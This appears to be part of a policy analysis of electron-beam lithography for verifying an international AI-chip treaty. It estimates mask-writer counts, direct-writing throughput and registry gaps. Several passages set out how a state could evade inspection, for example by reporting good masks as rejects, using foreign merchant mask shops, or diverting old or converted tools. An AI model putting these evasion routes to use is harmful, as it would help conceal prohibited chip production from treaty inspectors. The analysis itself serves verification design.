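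NuFlare's engineers reached a similar conclusion about the company's own multi-beam machine, which it had no obvious reason to talk down. Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000 and its application field*, estimated that the multi-beam design was faster than a shaped-beam writer only for masks with more than 200 billion shots per pass and resists that need more than 75 microcoulombs per square centimetre.

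So a state that wanted masks for a 7-nanometre DUV plant could probably manage with an older, shaped-beam machine. At 13 hours each, the highest average in the 2017 survey, the 24 to 48 critical masks would take one machine 13 to 26 days. Glen Scheid, who manages operations at Micron's mask centre, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Industry Luminaries Highlight Opportunities For Advancing The Non-EUV Leading Edge* that not everyone can buy multi-beam writers, and that this may explain some of the investment in shaped-beam ones.

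Listing shaped-beam writers too would formally close the gap, but it would bring in machines that have been in service for many years and may have changed hands. At the same panel, Chris Progler, the chief technologist of the mask maker Photronics, guessed that about half of a recent wave of more than 40 laser writers were replacing old tools, including shaped-beam writers, at the end of their lives. A state that wants an undeclared writer might look for one of those retired machines. The registry would have to record where each one went, and someone would have to confirm that those reported as scrapped had been destroyed.

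Laser writers are much less of a worry for AI chips. They draw most of the world's masks each year, according to Semiconductor Digest, but those are mainly coarse ones. Mycronic, the Swedish maker of the machines Progler was counting, lists write times of about 20 to 90 minutes and minimum line widths of roughly 500 to 700 nanometres for its SLX machines. The scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, so the finest of those lines would be about 125 nanometres wide on the wafer. A hidden plant could use a laser for its coarse layers but would still need an electron beam for the critical ones. Leaving lasers off the list therefore doesn't let the plant evade it, although using them reduces the electron-beam time the plant needs.

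### Old masks, imported masks and slow masks

A state could also avoid writing new masks by printing chips with masks made before the treaty. It could keep a set for a good AI processor or order a spare set before signing. Storage would not necessarily ruin the masks. Levenson, then editor of the trade magazine *Microlithography World*, warned that haze crystals can keep growing on a stored mask once they have started, but the same article describes a laser system that removes haze in about eight hours.

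Old masks are of limited use because each set is made for one design and one process. Mask makers distort the patterns to suit a particular scanner, resist and etch. A new plant with different equipment would have trouble making good chips with another plant's masks, and its engineers would want revised masks as they tuned the process. A state that could move an existing production line into hiding, with its staff and recipes, would avoid these problems, and a list of mask writers would not help against that. The treaty could require states to declare or destroy the masks for restricted chips, but a crate of them would be hard to find.

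The crate could be small. An advanced mask is a quartz plate about 15 centimetres square, with a standard thickness of 6.35 millimetres. It weighs about a third of a kilogram, so a set of 80 weighs about 26 kilograms before packaging. Companies also routinely ship masks across borders. Tom's Hardware reported that Toppan, Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing were running at full capacity to meet orders from Chinese companies, whose number had grown quickly under American sanctions. It counted 3,243 chip design firms in China.

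The writer that serves a hidden plant may therefore be in another country, perhaps one outside the treaty. A registry that covered only its members' writers would have little chance of detecting this. Investigators could get evidence from merchant mask shops, which have customers, invoices and shipping records, and whose staff handle the layout data. A treaty could require these shops to find out which plant each advanced mask was for. Captive shops, which chipmakers own and run for themselves, would be harder to investigate because their masks can go from writer to scanner without leaving the company.

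Research tools are the slowest way to get a mask, but a mask needs writing only once, so slowness matters less than it does for wafers. The formula for exposure time gives a rough idea. An advanced mask has a pattern area of about 135 square centimetres. Suppose the beam must expose a quarter of it, and take the dose and current from Karlsson‐Fernberg and Asplund's implant, 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre and 10 nanoamperes:

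t = (300 × 10⁻⁶ × 34) / (10 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

One tool would take about nine months to write the 24 critical masks at the low end, and a year and a half to write 48. A resist ten times more sensitive would cut the writing time to a little over a day per mask, but the lines would be somewhat rougher. A university with several tools could finish even sooner. Writing time alone therefore does not clearly rule out using research tools to make a mask set.

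Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. NuFlare specifies that its multi-beam writer will place every feature within about 1.3 nanometres of its intended position across the whole plate. A research tool takes several days to write the plate as many small fields, and it has to align each field with the next while the temperature and the beam drift. Multi-patterning makes accuracy harder still, because lines from one mask have to fall in the gaps between lines from another, and an error in either mask can close the gap. A determined laboratory might make usable masks for a less demanding chip, but it would probably struggle with a full 7-nanometre set. Nobody seems to have published a test.

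Sales records would not reveal every capable research machine either. TrendForce describes Xizhi, a Chinese electron-beam tool with a line width of 8 nanometres. Its makers intend it for institutes that export controls had cut off from foreign suppliers.

### What the writer has been drawing

Even if the registry were complete and every writer were at its declared address, the easiest way for a state to cheat would be to use one of its own declared machines. At ten hours a mask, the critical masks for a 7-nanometre DUV chip would take 3% to 5% of one writer's year. A company with ten writers could divide the work so that each drew two to five extra masks. Mask makers worldwide produce more than half a million masks a year.

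Rejected masks would provide cover for hidden production. The mask makers in the eBeam Initiative's 2020 survey reported that 91% of their EUV masks were good. At that yield, a mask writer that draws 876 masks a year produces about 79 failures, which is nearly a whole set. If nobody checks the rejected plates, the owner could report good masks as failures and send them to a hidden plant.

Registering a mask writer's location would help against a state trying to equip a secret mask shop, but it would not reveal misuse of a declared writer. To detect that, inspectors would need records showing when each job started and ended, which plate was on the stage, and which data file the machine drew. They could then ask to see the mask from each job, or its remains if it was rejected, and trace every good mask to a declared plant. They could compare the data files by digital fingerprint without looking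 at the designs.

The records would be more informative for shaped-beam writers, where a long job suggests a complicated layer, than for multi-beam writers. Inspectors could count a multi-beam writer's jobs but would learn almost nothing from their length, so they would have to rely on the data files.

Good mask-writing records would give the treaty body earlier notice than scanners could, because masks are made before the wafers are printed. In 2017, according to Semiconductor Engineering, the average time to make and deliver one mask was approaching 12 days for the 10- and 7-nanometre generations, and a full set takes longer. An unexplained set of critical masks in a declared shop's log would point to an undeclared plant before that plant had printed any chips from them. This works only if the state uses a declared shop and the owner cannot edit the log.

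### Following the plates

The treaty body could instead track the masks. Each plate would get an identity number before writing and keep it until it was destroyed under supervision. This would be impractical for half a million masks a year, most of them for chips outside the scope of an AI treaty. It would be easier for the critical masks of AI processors. Chen estimates that a plant replaces each EUV mask twice a year, so each production line would need about 26 plates a year for a product with 13 EUV layers. Tracking would make it harder to divert masks from a declared shop to an undeclared plant, but it would not detect masks made on an undeclared writer.

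Another check is to account for blanks, the unpatterned plates. The number a mask shop buys should equal the masks it delivered, the plates it rejected and the plates still in stock. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of balance for uranium. The method suits EUV because the many-layered blanks are hard to make and have few other uses. Progler cited a forecast that EUV would make up only 7% of all masks by 2027. Out of a total of half a million, that is about 35,000 plates a year, which is few enough to account for.

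Optical blanks are far less promising. Makers of car chips and display drivers buy them too, and the hundred or so plates that a hidden DUV plant needs would be about 0.02% of a year's supply. A state could set that many aside before the treaty began, or buy them in small lots. Tracking blanks would therefore have much the same gap as listing only multi-beam writers: it would cover EUV well but the DUV route that SMIC took poorly. At a declared shop, though, counting optical blanks would still be an easy way to check the log. If the shop has bought 1,000 plates, logged 876 jobs and kept 20 plates in stock, 104 plates are unaccounted for, which is enough for a full set.

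## How many AI chips could direct writing produce?

A plant that wrote its patterns directly on wafers would need no masks, so checks on mask shops would not detect it. But it would make very few chips. A state that rebuilt one of today's best mask writers to work on wafers could perhaps pattern 40 to 60 chips the size of an H100 in a year, and many of those would not work. It would need dozens of such machines to make the about 320 H100s required for a 90-day training run at the MIRI draft's limit. Machines designed for direct writing could do better, but the one that came closest to production wrote much coarser patterns, and its maker went bankrupt in 2018.

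### Exposure time for one layer

The exposure-time formula used for the implant also gives the minimum writing time for a whole wafer. It needs one more term, the pattern density ρ, which is the share of the wafer's area that the pattern covers:

t = D × A × ρ / i

A standard production wafer is 300 millimetres across, so its area is 707 square centimetres. Suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the pattern covers half the wafer. With a beam of 1 nanoampere,

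t = (100 × 10⁻⁶ × 707 × 0.5) / (1 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 35 million seconds, or about 410 days.

With 100 nanoamperes it takes about 4 days. Both times are for a single layer and exclude stage movements, alignment and beam settling. A scanner prints a layer in about 15 seconds, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, so even the faster beam is more than 20,000 times slower.

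Spot-beam tools can handle wafers of this size. *Quantifying throughput improvements for electron-beam lithography using a suite of benchmark patterns* (Hartley, Crosland and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool in Albany, New York, that routinely exposed such wafers. But they were for testing measuring instruments and process equipment, not for making chips to sell.

A plant could save time by drawing less with the beam. In one scheme, a scanner prints a layer as plain parallel lines, and the beam only cuts the lines where the circuit needs a gap. *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013) cites a proposal by Multibeam in which the cuts cover 5% of the wafer. At that density, the 410 days become 41, and the 4 days become about ten hours. This would help a hidden plant very little, though, because it would already have a scanner, which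 could make the cuts with a few extra masks in far less time.

### Why finer lines take longer

Raising the beam current speeds up writing but blurs the spot, because electrons repel each other. A tool therefore needs a low current to draw the finest lines, and 100 nanoamperes is normally too much for the critical layers of an advanced chip. IMS's first production mask writer splits a total current of about 1 microampere among 262,144 beams, so each carries only about 4 picoamperes.

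The other way to save time is to use a more sensitive resist, which needs a lower dose. But electrons arrive at random, so if the dose is too low, some small areas will receive too few to expose them properly. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square 10 nanometres on a side receives about 620 electrons on average, and the number typically varies by about 4% from one square to the next. A 5-nanometre square receives about 156, with a variation of 8%.

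Mack's paper works out how many are enough. It treats the resist as a grid of tiny blocks, each of which needs a certain number of chemical events, N, to be exposed. The number varies randomly by about √N. Suppose a block fails if it gets fewer than half the intended events, and the chipmaker can tolerate about one failure in a billion, which means keeping the failure point six standard deviations below the average. Then

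N − 6√N = N / 2, so N = 144.

A smaller block still needs 144 events. If its width, length and depth are all halved, it has an eighth of the volume, so a beam of the same intensity takes eight times as long to produce them. The wafer also has four times as many blocks to write. Halving the line width therefore makes writing the wafer take 8 × 4 = 32 times as long.

Donald Tennant had already found this pattern in the mid-1990s by comparing the speeds of many kinds of lithography tool. Tennant's law says that the area a tool can write each second is proportional to the fifth power of its resolution:

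area per second = k × R⁵

Here R is the width of the finest line in nanometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives k as about 4.3 for 1995, with area in square nanometres. At that value, a tool drawing 100-nanometre lines would take 19 days to cover a 300-millimetre wafer, and one drawing 20-nanometre lines would take about 163 years.

The law is a trend rather than a physical constant, and k rises as tools improve. IMS's mask writer can write lines of 24 to 30 nanometres and covers an advanced mask in ten hours, which implies a k thousands of times higher than in 1995. However, Mack argues that the fifth-power trade-off still applies to multi-beam tools unless the writing intensity also rises. Scanners avoided the trade-off for decades because they print about 100 billion pixels at once and had light to spare.

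### A mask writer rebuilt for wafers

A multi-beam mask writer is the most powerful electron-beam machine in regular production use, so it is a natural candidate for conversion to direct writing. A generous assumption is that it could cover a wafer as quickly as it covers the same area of mask. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 5.2 mask patterns of 104 by 130 millimetres. Tekscend gave a range of 7 to 12 hours per mask for its machine in Dresden, so one wafer layer would take 37 to 63 hours.

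If the chip has 20 critical layers for the beam to write and the plant prints the rest another way, the machine needs 730 to 1,260 hours per wafer and finishes 7 to 12 wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about 60 H100-sized chips, so the yearly output is 420 to 720 chips before losses to defects. If only 12 layers need the beam, output is two-thirds higher than in the 20-layer case. If the plant has no scanner and the beam has to write 80 layers, output is a quarter of the 20-layer case.

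The beam current allows this speed. A multi-beam writer takes the same time whatever the pattern density, so at a current of 1 microampere and a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, each layer takes at least about 20 hours.

The estimate is nevertheless an upper limit, mainly because it ignores that features on the mask are four times as large as on the wafer. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2016 that the smallest helper shapes on EUV masks, which sharpen the printed image, were 32 to 40 nanometres wide, or 8 to 10 nanometres at chip scale. To draw a chip directly in the same detail as its mask, the machine needs pixels a quarter as wide, and therefore 16 times as many per square centimetre.

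An H100 is almost as large as the biggest chip a scanner can print, so each of its masks carries one copy of the pattern. Writing one layer of a chip directly therefore takes about as many pixels as writing one mask, and about as long, 7 to 12 hours. Twenty layers take 140 to 240 hours, so a machine that never stopped would write 37 to 63 chips a year.

Tennant's law suggests a slowdown of a similar size. Platzgummer and colleagues demonstrated lines at a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern) of 24 nanometres. Reducing that to 13 nanometres, about the limit of today's standard EUV scanners, would slow the machine by a factor of (24/13)⁵, or about 21, compared with about 11 from counting pixels.

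Neither calculation includes the engineering needed to adapt a mask writer to production wafers. IMS exposed test patterns on 150-millimetre silicon wafers, so the beam works on silicon. But a mask writer's stage and vacuum chamber are built for a square plate about 150 millimetres wide, and a production wafer is 300 millimetres across. Alignment is also harder than on a mask blank, which has no existing pattern to match. Each layer of a chip must line up with the ones underneath to within a few nanometres, on a wafer that earlier processing has slightly warped.

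The beams would also need to be narrower. Platzgummer and colleagues expected to shrink them from 20 nanometres to 10, and eventually to 5, by changing the aperture plate, but the finest lines would also require less blur in the lenses. Speed is also limited by the data path, which feeds the pattern to the beams. Platzgummer told LaPedus (2016) in *Deploying Multi-Beam Mask Writers* that the IMS machine was not clearly better than shaped-beam writers until the company made its data path ten times faster. Platzgummer added that the machine could write a mask in less than ten hours, but that temperature effects make this increasingly difficult.

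### Attempts to build a production machine

A converted mask writer would be far too slow for chipmakers. Platzgummer and colleagues put the industrial target at 100 wafers an hour, which takes more than 2 milliamperes of beam current, over a thousand times what the IMS mask writer delivers. The formula for exposure time gives the same result. At 100 wafers an hour, each wafer gets 36 seconds, in which 2 milliamperes delivers about 100 microcoulombs to every square centimetre.

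They thought the gap could be closed by making the electron columns small enough to fit 50 to 100 of them above one wafer, then running 10 to 20 of the resulting tools side by side. They called this technically possible but a great challenge, and said it would take substantial investment in data handling and system engineering. Several companies had already started on roughly this approach.

The Dutch company Mapper Lithography got furthest with full-wafer writing. In 2009 Kampherbeek and Wieland's *How to save over $100 mln per year on lithography cost?* promised machines that would each occupy one square metre and expose 10 wafers an hour, for chips of the 22-nanometre generation and beyond. The design split one source into many beams that never cross at a common point, where the electrons would crowd together and repel each other. By 2013 Mapper planned to use 13,200 tiny columns with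 49 beams each, about 650,000 beams in all. Ten such units together would deliver 1.7 milliamperes.

The machine that Mapper installed at CEA-Leti, a French research institute in Grenoble, had 65,000 beams, a tenth of that number. One of the company's engineers said in a presentation, *MAPPER* (Stegemann, 2018), that its full column had been working since August 2017 and was "getting close" to covering a whole wafer in 60 minutes. In a standard test, it exposed 100 fields of 5 by 5 millimetres, less than 4% of a wafer's area, in under an hour. The test pattern had a half-pitch of 60 nanometres, suitable for chips of the 40-nanometre generation.

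Stegemann advertised more than 450 wafers a month for Mapper's machine, compared with fewer than 25 for a traditional electron-beam tool. A later model with over a million beams was supposed to reach the 28-nanometre generation, and a cluster of units would have written more than 40 wafers an hour. But Mapper was no longer selling the machine mainly as a replacement for scanners. The proposed uses included optical components, small production runs and security chips in which the beam writes a unique code on a single layer.

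Mapper ran out of money before it could build the later model. Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018) reported that the company had struggled for years to find financing and that the Dutch government had called in its loans. A court declared Mapper bankrupt on 28 December 2018, when it had about 270 employees. A month later, ASML agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property and said it would offer jobs to the research and assembly staff, some of them in its EUV programmes (ASML, 2019). ASML therefore has most of the knowledge needed to revive the design, and regulators would already be monitoring ASML under any chip treaty.

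KLA-Tencor, an American maker of inspection equipment, worked on reflective electron-beam lithography (REBL). Its machine bounced electrons off a chip instead of sending beams through holes. The chip had over a million pixels, each of which could be switched to reflect electrons towards the wafer or not. The company's contract with DARPA, the American defence research agency, set a target of 5 to 7 wafers an hour at a half-pitch of 45 nanometres, according to *REBL*, by Petric, Bevis and colleagues. The system would have had to reach 16 nanometres to be commercially viable. The paper describes building the pixel chip as very difficult.

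KLA-Tencor printed test patterns at 45 nanometres. A later review, *Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging* (Zywno, 2016), puts the writing speed on the order of one wafer an hour, well short of the target. DARPA had spent over $100 million and KLA-Tencor had built an early test machine before Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light* reported, citing several unnamed sources, that the company was leaving the market. KLA-Tencor declined to comment.

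IMS developed its multi-beam mask writer from a direct-writing programme that it called projection maskless lithography. *PML2* (2009) describes the aim as writing several wafers an hour at a half-pitch of 22 nanometres, using hundreds of thousands of beams. *50 keV electron-beam projection maskless lithography (PML2)* (Klein, Klikovits and colleagues, 2010) reports results from a test bench with about 2,500 beams.

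IMS then focused on masks, for which a single column delivering 1 microampere is enough, and in 2016 it was still postponing direct writing. The decision was commercial, so it does not show that direct writing on wafers is infeasible. But IMS, the company best placed to attempt the conversion, considered it a major development project, and a state working in secret would have less help from suppliers.

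**Multibeam** is the only one of the four companies that currently sells a production machine for direct writing. The machine's miniature columns have one beam each. In 2020 the company won a $38 million contract from the US Department of Defense to develop maskless patterning of entire wafers for chips of the 45-nanometre generation and coarser, according to Multibeam (2020). The contract covered only the wiring above the transistors. Multibeam (2025) says that the company shipped its first production system in 2024 and raised $31 million in 2025.

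That earlier system handled 200-millimetre wafers and drew 80-nanometre features. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, by LaPedus, describes the new MBX, which handles 300-millimetre wafers and draws features of 30 nanometres or slightly less. It can have about 18 columns, and Multibeam says it is ten times as productive as a single-beam tool. If the single-beam tool in that comparison runs at 10 nanoamperes, the MBX would take about four days to write one dense wafer layer, which works out at 270 H100-sized chips a year. But 30-nanometre lines are about twice as wide as the finest on an H100, so each chip would hold only about a quarter as many transistors.

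Multibeam's customers want the machine for other work. SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker, already has a Multibeam system. In July 2026 National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan ordered an MBX, which Multibeam plans to ship in 2027. Photonics Online's *Multibeam Secures First Taiwan Order For Newly Launched MBX Platform* says the university will use it for research, including joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers, and for writing the dense connections between chips in advanced packages. The machine can also put many trial designs on one wafer without a new mask for each.

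Packaging and prototyping are easier than writing the finest transistor layers, because connections between chips are much coarser and a prototype is useful even if it takes days to write. LaPedus reports that Multibeam is not really aiming at leading-edge processors or memory. Packaging still has some bearing on a treaty, because AI chips depend on dense connections between processor and memory. A state that had hidden a stock of processors and HBM could use an MBX to help join them. But optical machines can also pattern these connections, so the state could still join them without an MBX.

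### Output compared with treaty limits

For every machine, the table below assumes 20 critical layers, 60 chips per wafer, nonstop operation and SMIC's 20% yield. The last column shows how many machines it would take to make 320 working chips in a year.

| Machine | One wafer layer | H100-sized chips a year, before yield losses | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-beam tool at 1 nanoampere | 410 days | about 3 | about 600 |
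| Spot-beam tool at 100 nanoamperes, too coarse for the finest lines | 4 days | about 270 | 6 |
| Rebuilt mask writer, ignoring the finer features on wafers | 37–63 hours | 420–720 | 3–4 |
| Rebuilt mask writer, at full wafer detail | 420–720 hours | 37–63 | 26–44 |

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has a much lower threshold for monitoring. It would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rebuilt mask writer working at full wafer detail would make 7 to 13 working chips a year, so it would pass that threshold in between one and just over two years. On the most generous assumptions, it would take six to ten weeks.

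Passing the threshold would break the agreement, but 16 chips can't do much. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues say developing frontier AI takes thousands of chips. To make 10,000 working chips in a year, a state would need about 800 to 1,400 rebuilt mask writers.

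Patterning is also only part of making an AI chip. Whether a hidden plant patterned its wafers with light or with electrons, it would need equipment to deposit, etch, polish and test each layer, as well as a source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). LaPedus notes that all three HBM makers use EUV to make advanced memory, so a plant that made its own HBM would have more fine layers to write, leaving its electron-beam machines less time for processors. Buying or stockpiling HBM would be easier, but the plant would then depend on a supply that the treaty body watches.

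A slow plant would also be slow to fix its mistakes. Engineers improve a chip process by running wafers, finding what went wrong and trying again. If a machine takes more than a year to write a single wafer, they have very little to learn from. The 20% yield in the table comes from a commercial chipmaker that has scanners and years of production experience, so a plant relying on electron beams would probably do worse, at least at first.

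### What would change the answer

Spot-beam tools would matter only in very large numbers. About 600 of them, all running at 1 nanoampere for a year, could in principle supply one training run at the MIRI limit. A state would have to divert them from their usual work, match their patterns to within a few nanometres and keep them running day and night. Somebody would probably notice, but satellites might not find the data centre that used the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite surveillance reliably detects sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, whereas 320 chips would use about a third of a megawatt.

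The important measure for a production machine is how long it takes to write one critical layer on a full wafer. At 20% yield, 320 working chips require about 27 wafers, or 533 layers. One machine could write them in a year if each layer took about 16 hours, which is 26 to 44 times faster than a rebuilt mask writer at full wafer detail. A single tool with the 50 to 100 columns that Platzgummer and colleagues proposed would be fast enough if each column worked as well as the one in a mask writer. Nobody has built that tool, but if somebody did, it would be hard to justify leaving it out of the registry.

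A state could also settle for worse chips. Mapper's advertised rate of 450 wafers a month means 5,400 layers a year. At 20 layers per wafer, that is enough for 270 finished wafers, or about 16,000 large chips. The lines would be roughly four times as wide as the finest on an H100, so each chip would hold about a sixteenth as many transistors. One machine's yearly output would have about as many transistors as 1,000 H100s, before yield losses. The chips would be slower and use much more electricity for the same work, and the prototype never demonstrated the advertised rate in its standard test. Still, a revived Mapper machine would be more worrying than any research tool.

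The same state could print far more chips of that generation with an old DUV scanner. An immersion scanner's theoretical maximum is 2.4 million wafer passes a year, over 400 times Mapper's advertised rate. Direct writing at coarse resolution becomes attractive only if the treaty body controls old scanners so tightly that a state cannot hide even one.

The amount of computing a violation requires may change sooner than the machines do. If better algorithms kept cutting it to a third each year, the slowest of the rates Barnett cites, after three years a state could do with 12 chips what had taken 320. One or two rebuilt mask writers could make 12 chips in a year, while making 320 in that time would take 26 to 44 of the machines. Unless restrictions on AI research prevented this algorithmic progress, some electron-beam machines that are too slow to matter today would become useful to a cheating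 state, including machines it had bought years before.

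## How many tools exist, and can they be told apart?

The world probably has between 2,000 and 6,000 purpose-built electron-beam lithography tools. Most are spot-beam machines, and only a few hundred write masks. No complete public count seems to exist, so these estimates start from mask output, yearly sales and known customers. The range for spot-beam tools is the least certain.

| Class | Tools still usable | Main owners |
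|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam mask writers | 60–150 | Chipmakers' own mask shops and some merchant shops |
| Shaped-beam writers | 200–500 | Captive and merchant mask shops, some research institutes |
| Direct-writing machines built for full-wafer production | probably fewer than 10 | Contract chipmakers and research institutes |
| Spot-beam tools | 1,500–5,000 | Universities, national laboratories, plants making lasers and sensors |

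### Counting writers from their masks

Eleven mask makers reported nearly 600,000 masks for the year to June 2019. Shaped-beam writers drew 30% of them, at an average of 8.64 hours each, or about 1.55 million hours of writing. A year has 8,760 hours, so the work would keep 177 machines running nonstop. Machines are also idle during maintenance and when plates or data aren't ready. If they write half to four-fifths of the time, the eleven companies needed about 220 to 350 machines.

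The table gives a wider range because owners have since retired some machines and bought others, and because the survey didn't cover every mask shop. Its coverage of China is especially incomplete. Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q3 2025 earnings summary* describes demand for single-beam mask writers as strong, "especially in China". JEOL's single-beam mask writers use shaped beams, and a hidden 7-nanometre DUV plant could rely on this type of machine.

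The same method works for multi-beam writers, assuming they draw all the EUV masks. Progler cited a forecast of about 35,000 EUV masks a year by 2027. At the 91% yield and 12.14 hours per mask in the eBeam Initiative's 2020 survey, making them would take 53 machines running nonstop, or about 65 to 105 at realistic rates of use. Newer machines are faster, which lowers the estimate. But mask shops also use multi-beam writers for the most demanding optical masks, as a panellist said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*, so the number could be well over 100.

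Most multi-beam mask writers are probably in the captive shops of the leading chipmakers. Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as manufacturers that depend on fast mask writing. Merchant shops have them too, and one got its first production model in 2016. Tekscend Photomask's machine in Dresden, announced in November 2024, was the first in Europe. The number will probably grow. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025), 88% of the industry experts who answered expected purchases of these machines to rise over the next three years.

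### Research tools and production tools

Spot-beam tools have no comparable record of output, so their number has to be estimated from sales. The only yearly total available is in a commercial report, Global Info Research's *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market 2025*, which puts 2025 production at about 248 machines of all types, with an average price of about $7.1 million. Market-research firms rarely explain how they count, so the figure is only a rough guide.

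The average price helps separate the two groups. If a spot-beam tool costs $1 million to $3 million and a mask writer costs $30 million to $50 million, the totals are consistent with yearly sales of about 200 spot-beam tools and 20 to 50 mask writers. If makers have sold 100 to 200 spot-beam tools a year and each lasts 15 to 25 years, 1,500 to 5,000 are still usable. Ten years of mask-writer sales at 20 to 50 a year would give 200 to 500 machines, which roughly agrees with the estimates from mask output.

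Company accounts don't narrow the range much. JEOL's annual securities filing, *有価証券報告書* (2026), reports sales of 48.1 billion yen for its industrial equipment business in the year to March 2026. That business makes spot-beam tools and shaped-beam writers, but also electron guns, plasma equipment and metal 3D printers.

In the filing, JEOL says it expects demand for spot-beam machines to grow because manufacturers use them to make the lasers in optical transceivers for AI data centres, and some are starting volume production. JEOL's *ランチョンセミナーのご案内* (2026), a notice for a conference seminar, says that customers once bought its electron-beam tools mainly for research and development but now also use them to produce sensors for car collision-avoidance systems and lasers for 5G base stations. The notice promotes the JBX-8100FS, a model that a university and a laser plant could both own. A registry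 that exempted "research tools" would therefore have to define them by owner or by use, and both can change while the machine stays the same.

There are far fewer full-wafer machines built for production. Multibeam (2026) names SkyWater and National Tsing Hua University as customers, and Mapper's prototype may still be in Grenoble. Even with a few unannounced customers, the total is unlikely to reach ten.

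### What the makers' records would show

Few companies make these tools, which is the main reason to think a count is possible. IMS and NuFlare make the multi-beam writers. JEOL and NuFlare sell shaped-beam mask writers, and Vistec in Germany also makes shaped-beam machines. JEOL, Raith in Germany and Elionix in Japan make spot-beam tools. If these companies opened their delivery records to the treaty body, it would know the first owner of most machines within weeks.

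For some IMS writers, the registry could compare IMS's records with JEOL's. IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL partner to provide world’s 1st production Multi-Beam Mask Writer* (2017) describes a partnership in which IMS builds the part that generates and controls the beams, and JEOL builds the platform with its vacuum stage. An IMS delivery with no matching JEOL platform would need explaining.

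Makers also often know where a machine is years after selling it, because they service it. IMS Nanofabrication's job advertisement *Field Service Engineer (all genders)*, for a post in Dresden, describes hands-on work on multi-beam writers in customers' plants. JEOL lists subsidiaries in Taiwan, Shanghai and South Korea that maintain its equipment. Machines also need replacement parts. Blanking chips in IMS machines last more than 2.5 years on average, and some have lasted over 5.5, so anyone hiding one of these writers would need spares or a willing supplier within a few years.

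Universities often publish much of the information a registry would need. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists the tool's model, equipment number, cleanroom location and responsible engineer. The university publishes these details because it wants researchers to book the machine. A registry could start with such pages, although a state that wanted to hide a tool could take them down.

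Delivery records become less reliable with age. A maker knows the first buyer, but the tool may since have gone to a dealer, another laboratory or a scrapyard. Some old machines' makers no longer exist, and independent engineers can keep a simple tool running without the original supplier. More mask writers will soon change hands as owners replace old ones. Tekscend Photomask says it is replacing end-of-life tools in Europe, and both suppliers of multi-beam writers are developing mid-range models for owners who need replacements.

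A missing mask writer matters more than a missing spot-beam tool. If owners could not account for 5% of 3,000 spot-beam tools, the 150 missing would be a quarter of the about 600 needed to supply one training run at the MIRI limit in a year. The same share of 400 mask writers would be 20 machines, but any one that still worked could supply a hidden plant with masks.

Makers' records also miss tools that a country builds for itself. Zhejiang University's Xizhi was unveiled on 13 August 2025, after a trial at a customer's site, according to TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025). Chen's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (China Daily, 2025) reports that the machine accelerates electrons to 100 kilovolts and is already on sale. The Hangzhou government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) describes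 its precision as equal to that of mainstream equipment abroad.

A treaty body could check a Japanese machine in China against JEOL's records, but for Xizhi, a Chinese tool for developing quantum chips, it would depend on the maker's own declaration. That gap in the records matters more than Xizhi itself. A Chinese mask writer would create the same problem, with much more serious consequences.

### When a microscope becomes a lithography tool

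A scanning electron microscope already has most of the parts of a spot-beam tool. To draw with it, a laboratory adds a pattern generator, which turns the coordinates in a design file into voltages for the deflector, and usually a fast beam blanker. *Training and Maintenance of the Scanning Electron Microscope-Based Electron Beam Lithography System* (Han and Zhu, 2025) describes one such system, which Soochow University runs for students and researchers.

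Listing every microscope that could be converted would swamp the registry. JEOL's scientific instruments business, which includes its electron microscopes, had more than twice the sales of its industrial equipment business in the year to March 2026.

American export rules define these systems more narrowly. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a technology distributor's copy of part of the control list, includes item 3B991.b.1.j. This item covers electron-beam systems "specially designed" or modified for making masks or processing semiconductor devices, if they have any one of five features. One is a digital-to-analogue converter, the central component of a pattern generator, with an accuracy above 12 bits. Twelve bits give 4,096 positions, so the beam would move in steps of about 24 nanometres across a write field 100 micrometres wide. A note exempts general-purpose scanning electron microscopes.

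A registry could use the same boundary and count a microscope as a lithography tool once somebody fits it with a pattern generator and keeps it for drawing patterns. But an owner could remove the electronics before a visit. Asking sellers of pattern generators to report their customers would help, though a capable laboratory can build its own. Missing some converted microscopes would do little harm, because they are slow and usually place patterns less accurately than purpose-built tools.

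Some specialised microscopes are better candidates for conversion. LexBlog's *European Commission Revises Dual Use List* (2025) notes that the EU added an entry for such instruments, 3B503, that year. The criteria in an American entry, reproduced in *Classification Details*, are position calibration by laser interferometer, images of more than 200 million pixels, and neighbouring fields that join to within 50 nanometres. These criteria concern imaging chips, but a lithography tool also needs accurate positioning and well-joined fields.

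### How export lists divide the tools

The main export-control entry for lithography, 3B001.f, treats mask making and direct writing separately. Its wording is similar in Europe and America because the lists have a common source. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements several international arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states, not including China, coordinate controls on sensitive technology.

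The European Union's official list (2022) and the American text in Westcon-Comstor give the same limits for mask making. The direct-writing limits below come from the American text. Britain's 1994 list, in *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, put both kinds of tool in one entry, 3B006.b.

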